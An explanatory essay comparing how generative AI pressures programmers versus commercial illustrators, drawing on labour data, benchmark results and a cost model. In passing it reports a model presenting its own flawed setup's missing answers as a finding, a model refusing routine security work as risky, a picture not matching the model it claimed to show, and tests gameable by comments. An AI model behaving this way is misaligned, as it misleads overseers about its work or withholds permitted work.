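# Automating software engineering and commercial art: why programmers and illustrators face different pressures from generative AI

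## Programmers, illustrators and what it means to replace them

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or pictures on request, after training on very large collections of examples that people made. Programmers and commercial artists both encountered it early, and they now work beside, and sometimes compete with, systems that produce in minutes something close to what they sell. The two trades face different pressures. The quality of the AI explains part of the difference, but much also depends on how customers buy the work and how much harm a bad result does them.

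### What programmers and artists sell

Programmers, whose job titles include software developer and software engineer, are paid for more than writing code. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need, design the pieces of a system and plan how they fit together, then test, document and maintain the result. The guide describes many developers as leaving the coding to others. In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) doubt this, concluding from the duties people report that today's developers are hands-on coders. The programmer Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that engineers do write code, but "the craft has always been figuring out what code to write".

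Most software developers are salaried employees. The United States had about 1.7 million software developer jobs in 2025, and the careers site MyFuture reports that only 3 per cent of developers are self-employed. Many of the others work for firms that serve outside clients. Crane and Soto find that about 40 per cent of coders, whom they define by how important programming is to their occupation, work in an industry made up largely of software contractors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts 29 per cent of developers in the same industry. By either estimate, a company that buys software usually pays its own employees or a contractor that has employees.

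Illustrators make finished pictures to order. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* lists books, magazines, greeting cards, wrapping paper and textiles among the uses, and The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) includes private commissions among the steady markets. In the United States 58 per cent of craft and fine artists work for themselves. That figure is only a rough guide because the category also includes potters and sculptors, but the way illustrators charge also suggests that many are self-employed. In Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026*, 174 of 342 illustrators said they set a fee for each project and only 41 a day rate, while most of the others mixed methods. In 2020 Design Week's *Illustrators’ Survey 2019/2020 reveals continued financial struggle of profession* reported that more than half of illustrators worked mainly on small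 commissions, under £500. The fee often buys a licence, meaning permission to use the picture in agreed ways, and one of Creative Boom's respondents reckoned that handing over the full copyright roughly triples the price.

Concept artists design how characters, places and objects will look before a studio builds the game or film. Most of the jobs are in video games, according to Prospects' *Concept artist*, a British careers guide, and freelance contracts typically run from two weeks to three months. The work is closer to engineering drawing than outsiders tend to assume. Ibrahim Idris, one of the artists in Creative Bloq's *What is concept art?*, gave the hero of the game *Tales of Kenzera: Zau* a long scarf but had to shorten it to above the knee because the cloth deformed badly in 3D. Studios outsource much of their game art, so concept artists also prepare model sheets, which are technical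 drawings for the 3D artist who sculpts the character and who may work at another company and have a different first language. The paintings on loading screens are mostly key art, which is closer to illustration. An AI system that paints a convincing loading screen has therefore done most of an illustrator's commission but little of a concept artist's job.

### The AI systems

A language model is an AI system that learns from text and writes text and code; many current ones also read and make pictures. On its own, it produces code for a person to run, while a coding agent can also run the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that works in a loop with tools, reading and writing files and running commands and tests until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are familiar examples.

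Use of these agents has spread quickly. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces of agents. They found traces in about 72 per cent of 12,794 projects started after late August 2025, compared with 26 per cent of older ones. The newer projects are disproportionately software about AI agents, so the share in ordinary companies may well be lower, though the search also misses some use.

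An image generator makes pictures from a written description, a reference picture or both. The version described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) also takes sketches and follows corrections over several rounds, which is roughly how an art director works with an illustrator. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Presumably most of these people would never have hired anyone to make the pictures, so the figure doesn't measure lost commissions.

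The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes how one subscription lets a customer generate visual assets in the same workspace as a coding agent. Since a small games company can get both code and pictures there, it is hard to attribute the different pressures on programmers and illustrators to differences in access to the technology.

### History: creative work was supposed to come last

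For about two decades, economists expected computers to take over routine work and assist people with the rest, an idea that *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) traces to David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. In the popular version, creative work would be automated last. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion upset this expectation in 2022. In November of that year, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues predicted in *Art Isn’t Dead, It’s Just Machine-Generated* (2022) that AI would replace artists long before programmers. They estimated the computing cost of a picture at about a tenth of a cent, compared with hundreds or thousands of dollars for commissioned work. Code assistants, they said, at best doubled a programmer's output because a person still had to check every line. They worked for a venture capital firm with an interest in the technology, and they compared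 the computing cost alone with an artist's whole fee, leaving out the work of choosing, correcting and defending the picture. Their view of code is also dated, because the assistants of 2022 suggested snippets and could not run tests.

### Tasks, commissions and jobs

"Replace" can apply to a task, a commission or a job. A task is a single activity, such as writing a test or colouring a sketch. A commission is one order for one fee, and a job is a bundle of tasks for which an employer keeps paying. A novelist who generates a cover instead of ordering one replaces a whole commission, including reading the brief, making rough sketches, painting the final image and emailing about the lettering. If a software company's coding agent takes over writing tests, the engineer loses one task but keeps the job. This saves a salary only if the agent takes over so many tasks that the company cuts a post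 or leaves one unfilled.

AI is a substitute when it does work that someone would otherwise have paid a person to do. It is a complement when it makes a worker more productive and the employer still needs the worker. Crane and Soto class coding assistants as complements because they let a coder finish sooner, and add that employment could then rise or fall depending on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper. The same program can be either, depending on how it is used. It is a complement for a concept artist who generates forty rough castles before drawing the real one, and a substitute if the art director generates the castles and hires nobody. Workers may also dislike a complement. In *Programmers and artists share the same fight against generative AI*, the programmer Witiko complained in May 2026 that colleagues who had enjoyed writing code were turning into managers of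 machines.

Economists often start from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues set the usual threshold in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023): a task counts if AI could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, keep that threshold and calculate

exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × task score),

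where a task scores 1 if a general AI system is enough by itself, ½ if the speed-up needs further software or visual capabilities, and 0 otherwise. Take an invented job with 60 per cent of its hours in tasks that score 1, 20 per cent in tasks that score ½, and the remainder at 0. Its exposure is 0.7. It would be a mistake to conclude that seven in ten such workers will go. Mouchel and colleagues state that exposure is neither displacement nor adoption nor a forecast of wages.

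The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. The ½ is a convention that data can't settle, and it matters in any comparison of a text trade with a picture trade. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a replication in which three recent models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average scores that differed 3.6-fold. Task lists can also mislead. The US Labor Department's list for software developers mentions so little coding that Crane and Soto's statistical procedure gave the occupation a low programming score, which they had to overrule.

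Even if a model scored perfectly, we would not know what happens to the rest of the job. The economist Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the exposed tasks. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one weak task lowers the quality of the whole product. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer designs at quality 0.5 and documents at 0.8, for a product worth 0.4. If a machine takes over the documentation at the same 0.8 and the engineer uses the free hours to raise the design to 0.8, the product rises to 0.64 and the engineer becomes more valuable. This only works while some task remains for the person. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, notes that bringing AI into a company is costly, so the fewer tasks a job has, the stronger the incentive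 to automate all of it. Making a single picture from a short brief involves about as few tasks as paid work can. By that reasoning, it is easier to replace outright than an engineering job with the same exposure.

### The replacement condition

A buyer who could use AI still has to decide whether it pays. The replacement condition is a deliberately simple way to set out that decision. The buyer uses AI when

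generation cost + checking and repair + expected loss from faults + expected loss from rejection < fee saved.

An expected loss is the probability of a bad event times the loss it would cause. A fault is a defect in the product itself, such as a security hole or a hand with six fingers. Rejection means that audiences refuse the work or lawyers object to it, even if it has no faults.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gives a formal model along similar lines. An organisation assigns each task to a human or an AI, whichever costs less once risks are included. For AI, these risks are unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. In the basic version, the cheaper worker gets the whole task, so a small change in cost can move the task from one to the other. The model is theoretical, with no estimates from real firms. It also counts the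 costs of human errors and absences, which the simple condition leaves out, so that condition's loss terms are best read as the extra loss from using AI rather than a human.

The figures below are all invented, though £350 is a realistic fee for a book cover, given the Design Week survey. The publisher would lose £2,000 if readers or lawyers rejected the cover, and the software company would lose £100,000 from a serious fault.

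| | Cover, 10% risk of rejection | Cover, 20% risk of rejection | Software feature, 2% risk of serious fault | Software feature, 4% risk of serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | £5 | £5 | £50 | £50 |
| Checking and repair | £60 | £60 | £900 | £900 |
| Expected loss from faults | £20 | £20 | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Expected loss from rejection | £200 | £400 | £0 | £0 |
| Total cost of using AI | £285 | £485 | £2,950 | £4,950 |
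| Fee saved | £350 | £350 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Does the buyer use AI? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The publisher switches when the risk of rejection passes 13.25 per cent, the point at which the total reaches £350. The software company switches at a 3.05 per cent risk of a serious fault. Even free generation would raise these thresholds only to 13.5 and 3.1 per cent. So the illustrator's commission depends mainly on whether people will accept an AI picture, while the programmer's depends on how often the code fails and how much it costs to detect failures beforehand.

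A salaried programmer isn't paid per job, so the £4,000 in the software column is a saving only if the employer cuts paid hours or puts them to better use. Most of the £900 for checking is also wages, quite possibly for the same programmer.

The deciding factor can also vary within a trade. In a drawing for a surgical manual, a misplaced artery could matter far more than readers' feelings about AI, and a script that renames one person's holiday photographs can fail and do almost no harm.

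## How much of each job AI can now do

AI systems finish some paid work in both trades without help, but on most complete projects they still fall short of a professional. The broadest evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The researchers bought past projects from freelancers, mostly through the marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 in 23 fields, including game development, architecture and logo design. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

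An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files and has to produce everything the professional delivered. Trained evaluators then compare the two deliverables and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but switched to an overall verdict because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 per cent of projects would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

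### The results so far

In October 2025 the best agent reached an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects. By mid-June 2026 the record was 4.17 per cent. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher, said in an interview that month that scores were "still in this very low region" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*).

Her remark soon went out of date. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 6.3 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and its Claude Fable 5 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects. Some of the rise may have come about because the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and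 5.2, so 15.8 per cent probably understates what AI can do in December 2026.

At an acceptance rate of 15.8 per cent, AI isn't yet the cheaper choice for every project. Fable 5 had a computing allowance of $150 per project. If it had spent the whole allowance every time, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, nearly five times the median fee, not counting the cost of paying someone to pick out the acceptable ones. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the allowance so that few projects would exhaust it. A buyer could also use AI only for the kinds of project it does well.

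It is hard to tell which kinds those are, since the Center for AI Safety gives one rate for all fields together. Sehwag told Dunham that evaluators sometimes preferred AI work to human work in image generation tasks such as logos. She attributed this partly to such work being subjective, so that a polished look can sway the judge. By contrast, she said, nobody will pay for a window design with the wrong dimensions, however attractive it looks.

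The Index also leaves out important parts of both trades. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development, the part of software that runs on a company's servers, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a website. They also excluded projects that required interaction with people, and the freelancers who sold them the work supplied briefs complete enough to work from, so an agent in this test never has to find out what a confused client wants. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviews AI tests, rates the Index "Not enough info" in its *Remote Labor Index* entry. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train on them, which leaves outsiders little to inspect.

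### What the failures look like

One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut (a pointed oval), and realistic pictures of the new design in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the Center for AI Safety found that the prongs, the small claws holding the stone, had a crude, rounded shape that a professional would not have left.

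Another project started from a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a home. The client wanted a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was a misshapen block with no surface materials. The Center for AI Safety notes that an AI judge would miss the mismatch unless it could open the 3D file and inspect the geometry.

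The bathroom picture failed because the client was buying a design for a room, and the picture did not correspond to one. An illustrator's client usually wants only the picture. The same image might well have been acceptable in a magazine article about bathrooms. A concept artist, however, is in the architect's position, because somebody has to build what the picture shows.

The third example was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice. The newer models' animation was smoother and matched the voice better. But the Center for AI Safety judged that none of Fable 5's work on the ring, the bathroom or the advertisement would pass as finished.

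### Why longer projects were not harder

Researchers often summarise a model's coding ability as a time horizon, meaning the longest task, measured in human working time, that the model can reliably complete. This works because AI fails more often on longer coding tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Index's projects by how long the professional had taken, it found that AI's success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

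Current models can finish some digital art and coding work in minutes, while the same work can take a person hours. They can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, though a skilled person can do both quickly.

Coding probably differs from the rest partly because errors build up. Later code depends on earlier code, so a long program has many points where a mistake can spoil what follows. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step would complete 10 steps without one about 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. In a detailed illustration, much of the time is spent drawing or painting the details. A forest may take a painter twenty hours because it has so many leaves, but an image generator produces leaves about as fast as empty sky.

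If this is right, the hours a picture takes are a poor guide to whether AI can make it, so a laborious style gives an illustrator little protection. Programmers do get some protection from the length of a project. But the flat result averages very different kinds of work, so longer projects could still be harder for AI within each field if the fields with long projects happen to suit AI.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

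The Remote Labor Index counts a project as a success or a failure. Epoch AI has tried a finer measure on its own employees' work, which includes graphic design and building software. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

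In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. This doesn't mean that AI could take over 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues say the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it, so the score would be zero by the all-or-nothing standard of the Remote Labor Index.

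The models did best where the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. For one graphic, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a graph cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

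The one clear success was basic chart-making. Epoch dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. AI agents have also improved considerably since February, when they failed all three tasks that Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave them from his own work. He describes the experiment in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

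Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averages about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models meets the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points in about a month.

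Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. These remaining weaknesses matter a good deal for design work, because a designer who shared them would settle for one adequate idea and keep it even when someone else had a better one.

### Coding agents in late 2026

Coding agents are now fast, cheap and usually right on routine programming. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used toolkit for building websites, tests agents on programming tasks in that toolkit. In September, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. The median run took 5.4 minutes, and all 63 cost $75, or about $1.20 each. The weakest of the 17 models listed scored 65 per cent. An earlier model, Fable 5, failed one task three times, apparently because it misclassified ordinary security work as a security problem.

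Agents can also work alone for much longer than a few minutes. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described MirrorCode, a test in which agents can spend weeks rebuilding existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56 per cent. Rebuilding a program is easier to specify than inventing one, because the original shows most of what the new version should do.

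Results are much worse on tasks chosen for difficulty. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents 206 professional tasks in eleven domains, including software engineering. At the start of November, the best model scored 12 per cent overall. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. Latent Space, a publication for people who build products with AI, had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its staff tried the model on every practical task they could think of and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". This is the impression of enthusiasts, but it is compatible with the test results if most of the tasks they tried were more like the Rails tasks than the GDPx ones.

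AI companies now rely heavily on these agents. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its new code, according to a November headline linked in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026). Other firms may be well below this, since Anthropic sells Claude to programmers and its engineers presumably know better than most how to use it. Writing code is also only part of the job, so an engineer who writes a tenth of the code could still have a full working week.

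### Image generators and finished artwork

There is less evidence about commissioned pictures. GDPx has no domain for visual art because Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. The logo results in the Remote Labor Index suggest that AI can match or beat a professional on a small, self-contained picture that the client judges by eye. The false bathroom render suggests that an image generator can make a convincing realistic scene even when the AI system that requested it can't build such a scene itself.

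Most commissions need more than one good picture. A picture book needs the same child on every page, wearing the same coat with the same number of buttons. Reference pictures and rounds of correction help keep these details consistent, but each added page gives the client another chance to notice a mismatch. Lettering has to be even more exact, because one wrong character in a brand name makes a label useless.

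Some clients also need files they can edit, and AI is currently worse at producing these than at making an illustration look finished. An animator may have to move an arm separately from the body, and a packaging designer may need to change the background for a new flavour. Both changes take extra work if the picture is flat. An AI agent can avoid this problem by using drawing software that keeps every shape as a separate object. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents such programs, including Inkscape for drawing and GIMP for editing images. The tree-care advertisement, which was built from separate shapes, improved noticeably with newer models but still fell short of a professional standard.

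### Concept art, step by step

Suppose a game studio wants a ferryman who carries the player across a haunted lake. The concept artist starts with the brief, which may be a paragraph long, and asks about what it leaves out, such as whether the ferryman ever leaves the boat or fights the player later. An AI system could draft such questions, but the answers depend on what the game's makers have in mind, most of which isn't written down.

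The artist then looks for references, perhaps photographs of river boats, oilskin coats and old lanterns. Studios have begun to use AI for this. Destructoid reported in December 2025 that Larian Studios, which made *Baldur's Gate 3*, used generative AI to explore references for concept art. Its chief executive, Swen Vincke, said this had not brought big efficiency gains. He also denied that the studio was replacing its 23 concept artists, and said it was hiring more.

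Artists who receive AI references from clients are much less relaxed about them. The website This Week in Videogames interviewed twelve game concept artists, whose experience ranged from small independent games to the largest studios. According to Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier*, which summarizes the interviews, all twelve said image generation had made their work more difficult, even when the AI pictures served only as reference. Paul Scott Canavan, a Scottish art director, said that more and more clients generate roughly what they want and ask him for "something like this", which he thinks invalidates the whole creative process.

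A clearer picture of the client's wishes can make the artist's job harder, perhaps because it settles design choices before anyone has thought about them. A client who asks an image generator for a spooky ferryman gets one with a lantern, a hood and a torn coat, and may become attached to the coat. The artist then has to make a coat that nobody designed work on a moving character, or persuade the client to give it up. With a written brief, the artist could have suggested something else without hurting anyone's feelings.

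Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, and concept artists have an obvious stake in the answer. Nobody timed their work with and without AI references. But Vincke's studio had chosen the tool, so he had little reason to play down its benefits, and he didn't claim large savings.

After research, the artist draws silhouettes, solid black shapes that test whether players will recognise the character at a distance. An image generator can make dozens in the time an artist needs for a few, so AI could take over much of the drawing at this stage, though a person still has to choose among the results. Hong found that AI models reuse ideas and stop at a first attempt, which is a handicap when the purpose is to find a shape that no other game has.

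The artist next revises the chosen design with the art director, often several times. An image generator can lengthen the oar or age the face when told to. It is less useful when the director says only that the ferryman feels wrong, because working out why takes the artist's skill.

The last task is drawing the sheets that a 3D modeller builds from. The front, side and back views must show the same object, down to where the coat fastens and how the lantern hangs. An image generator produces each view as a picture, and the views can contradict each other. The malformed bathroom and the crude ring prongs came from a different task, in which AI agents made 3D models directly, but they suggest that AI is weakest where a design has to work as a solid object. A mistake on the sheet wastes the modeller's time, so the studio would want an artist to check it even if AI drew every view.

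### A software feature, step by step

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers send one order to several addresses. An engineer first finds out what the shop needs, such as whether each parcel should have its own delivery charge and what happens if a customer returns only one. Coding agents can list such questions too, but the shop's managers have to answer them, and they may disagree.

Next the engineer works out how to fit the feature into the existing system. The shop's database may allow only one address per order, and the invoices, the warehouse software and the refund page would then all depend on that limit. An agent can search the code for every place that uses an address far faster than a person can. Deciding whether to change the database or build a simpler workaround takes judgement, and the models are likely to do worse at this because they are weak at open-ended work.

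Once the rules are settled, the feature is the kind of well-defined task that agents do best, and the agent can write most of the code. The Rails results suggest that each piece may take minutes and cost a few dollars at most. Agents also do much of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can create a website, check that its features work, install and test software, and troubleshoot on-screen problems. It can place a trial order with two addresses, see that the total is wrong, and go back to the code.

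Before customers see the feature, someone at the shop normally reviews the change and decides whether to release it. Agents can do part of this work too, but the shop is still responsible to customers for lost parcels and wrong charges.

The table compares the two jobs. Its ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and they would be different for a simple game character or a risky change to a payment system.

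| Stage | Concept art | AI's share | Software feature | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is needed | Reading and questioning the brief | Small | Agreeing the rules with the shop | Small |
| Research and planning | Collecting references | Partial, and artists dispute its value | Searching the code and choosing a design | Partial |
| First version | Drawing silhouettes | Large | Writing the code | Large |
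| Revision | Iterating with the art director | Partial | Testing and fixing | Large |
| Handover | Drawing sheets for modellers | Partial, with close checking | Review and release | Partial |

AI does the most in the middle stages of both jobs. Programmers gain more from this, because code that an agent has written and tested can go into the product once someone approves it. Concept artists still have to do most of the design after AI generates a set of silhouettes.

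A single illustration goes through few stages after the first version. The commission is complete once the art editor likes the picture and the file prints properly.

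## How buyers check code and pictures

An art editor can judge most of a picture by looking at it. No training is needed to notice that a ferryman has three hands. An imperfect picture may still be usable, since few magazine readers will notice if his boat has the wrong number of ropes. Some audiences reject AI pictures whatever their quality, and closer inspection won't reduce that risk.

Code has to run, give the right results, resist attack and remain easy to change for years, and the buyer can check only some of this. The manager of the online shop can place an order with two addresses and see whether both parcels arrive, but can't see whether a stranger could read the addresses, or whether next year's programmer will be able to change the delivery charges without breaking refunds. Programmers therefore write tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the result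 with the right answer. One test might order two £10 mugs for two addresses, with £3 delivery each, and fail unless the total is £26. Once written, the test takes almost no effort to repeat after every change.

Appenzeller and colleagues predicted that AI would replace artists first, partly because creative work, unlike code, often has no strict standard of correctness. But the need for correct code has also helped AI developers, because tests can check code just as well without a programmer's supervision.

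### Training on tests

Developers use tests to train models by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, a computer tests each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls the test result a verifiable reward. Nobody has to read a patch, meaning a proposed change to a program, to find out whether it passes all the tests.

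*CodeMidas* (2026) scores each attempt at a task relative to the model's other attempts at it. In simplified form, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the average is subtracted from each result. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that are hard for the model but not impossible. *SWE-Universe* (2026) removed tasks that were too easy or too difficult before training, and one of its models then improved from about 32 to 42 per cent on a set of programming problems.

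Coding agents also use tests to correct their own work, but most pictures can't be tested this way. Developers can collect people's ratings of pictures and train on those, but people are slow and they disagree, and no program can establish that a character looks sad enough. This difference probably helps explain why coding agents have improved so quickly, though strong customer demand must have helped too.

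### Choosing one picture, combining a hundred parts

If one generated picture in five is acceptable, a buyer who generates 20 has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^20) of getting at least one acceptable picture, and only has to recognise it. Appenzeller and colleagues estimated that writing a request and picking a basic image from a dozen took under a minute.

Like the coding agent's 100 steps, a program with 100 parts works only if every part does. If AI gets each part right 99 per cent of the time, the whole program works with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. So a picture generator that usually fails can serve its buyer better than a code generator that rarely gets a part wrong. Tests remove much of this disadvantage. If they catch nine faults in ten and the agent fixes those, each part is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the whole program works about 90 per cent of the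 time. Instead of having faults repaired, a buyer with perfect tests could generate five complete programs, with about a 90 per cent chance that at least one worked.

These sums assume that each picture or part succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice failures cluster. If an image generator can't handle one brief in four, but does well enough on the rest to average one acceptable picture in five overall, twenty tries will succeed only about 75 per cent of the time, because extra tries don't help with the impossible briefs. In code, clustering helps buyers by leaving more programs with no faults, but it can also weaken the tests. If an agent misunderstands the shop's delivery rules and also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake, and the faulty code will pass.

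### Faults that pass the tests

Tests miss a lot even when people write them. One estimate comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the projects' tests. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke another part of the program or did not fix the original problem.

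The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so current agents probably do better. The maintainers also accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human patches that their own projects had adopted, so the standard for code is evidently partly a matter of taste too. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that also works may fail it.

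Security faults are harder to notice because the program does what the buyer asked. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real security holes. The instructions described only what the program should do. Hidden tests then checked whether it worked and replayed an attack on it. The agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1 per cent. About two-thirds or more of its working programs were therefore open to attack.

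That doesn't mean most AI code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases and drew every task from a place where an earlier version of the software had already failed. Their instructions also never asked for security. A buyer can ask for it, but one who doesn't know what to ask for will probably leave it out too. Some of the security tests the researchers inherited were flawed because they inspected a program's text instead of running it. Code could sometimes pass by including certain comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. A model trained on such tests might learn to write those comments instead of making the code secure.

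Other faults only make the program harder to change. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic code checkers on about 302,600 changes that AI assistants made to public projects. Between 7.5 and 14.8 per cent of the changes introduced at least one problem, depending on the assistant. Of these problems, 89.3 per cent were code smells, which are signs of poor structure that need not stop a program working. In a more serious case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a name in an Intel project but never defined the name, and the error stayed for over three weeks. Of the problems tracked, 22.7 per cent were still present in the latest version. The figures indicate how much upkeep AI code needs, but they don't show that human code needs less, because people leave such problems behind too.

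A hidden fault in code can become very expensive, and it is hard to think of an illustration that could do comparable damage. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes an update that passed its load tests, which imitate heavy traffic, and ran without trouble for more than three months. Microsoft had concentrated the tests on weaker machines, but the fault was worse on newer ones. In November 2026 traffic surged while capacity was low, and within two hours more than 80 per cent of the affected servers had stopped responding. There is no sign that AI wrote the update, but tests of AI code can have the same gap.

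### More code than people can read

Human review before release is meant to catch what the tests miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but had 1.5 times as many reviewers.

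The reviewers kept up partly by reading less. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19 to about 84 per cent. AI changes that people did review took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance than comparable changes made without AI. That interval includes waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily do 20 per cent more work.

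The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, in which case human checking protects fewer programming jobs than it seems to. Or defects may be building up unnoticed. He and colleagues find no sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects never lead to a reversal. They also cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI was no harder for later developers to work on than other code. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may have moved less of their checking to machines.

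### Pictures that must match, code that can be thrown away

Appenzeller and colleagues' argument works best for a single picture. Production art has to match a brief, a model sheet and all the earlier pictures. *Beyond Generation* (Kawa, 2026) reports detailed time records for two picture books of 15 illustrations each, one drawn by hand and one made with the image generator Midjourney. The main drawing stage took 1,203.6 hours by hand and 1.2 hours with AI, but Kawa then spent 235 hours correcting the AI results, or nearly 16 hours per picture.

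More than half of the correction time went into making the pages consistent, with 72 hours spent on style and 61 on continuity between scenes. Removing stray marks and evening out textures took only 12 hours. Even with these corrections, the whole book took 320 hours instead of 2,163, or 85 per cent less time. The comparison comes from one artist's account of two different books, and it leaves out the time spent building the software. Kawa also used about 200 earlier artworks to guide the style, which a client without an artist would not have. Newer image generators may need less correction.

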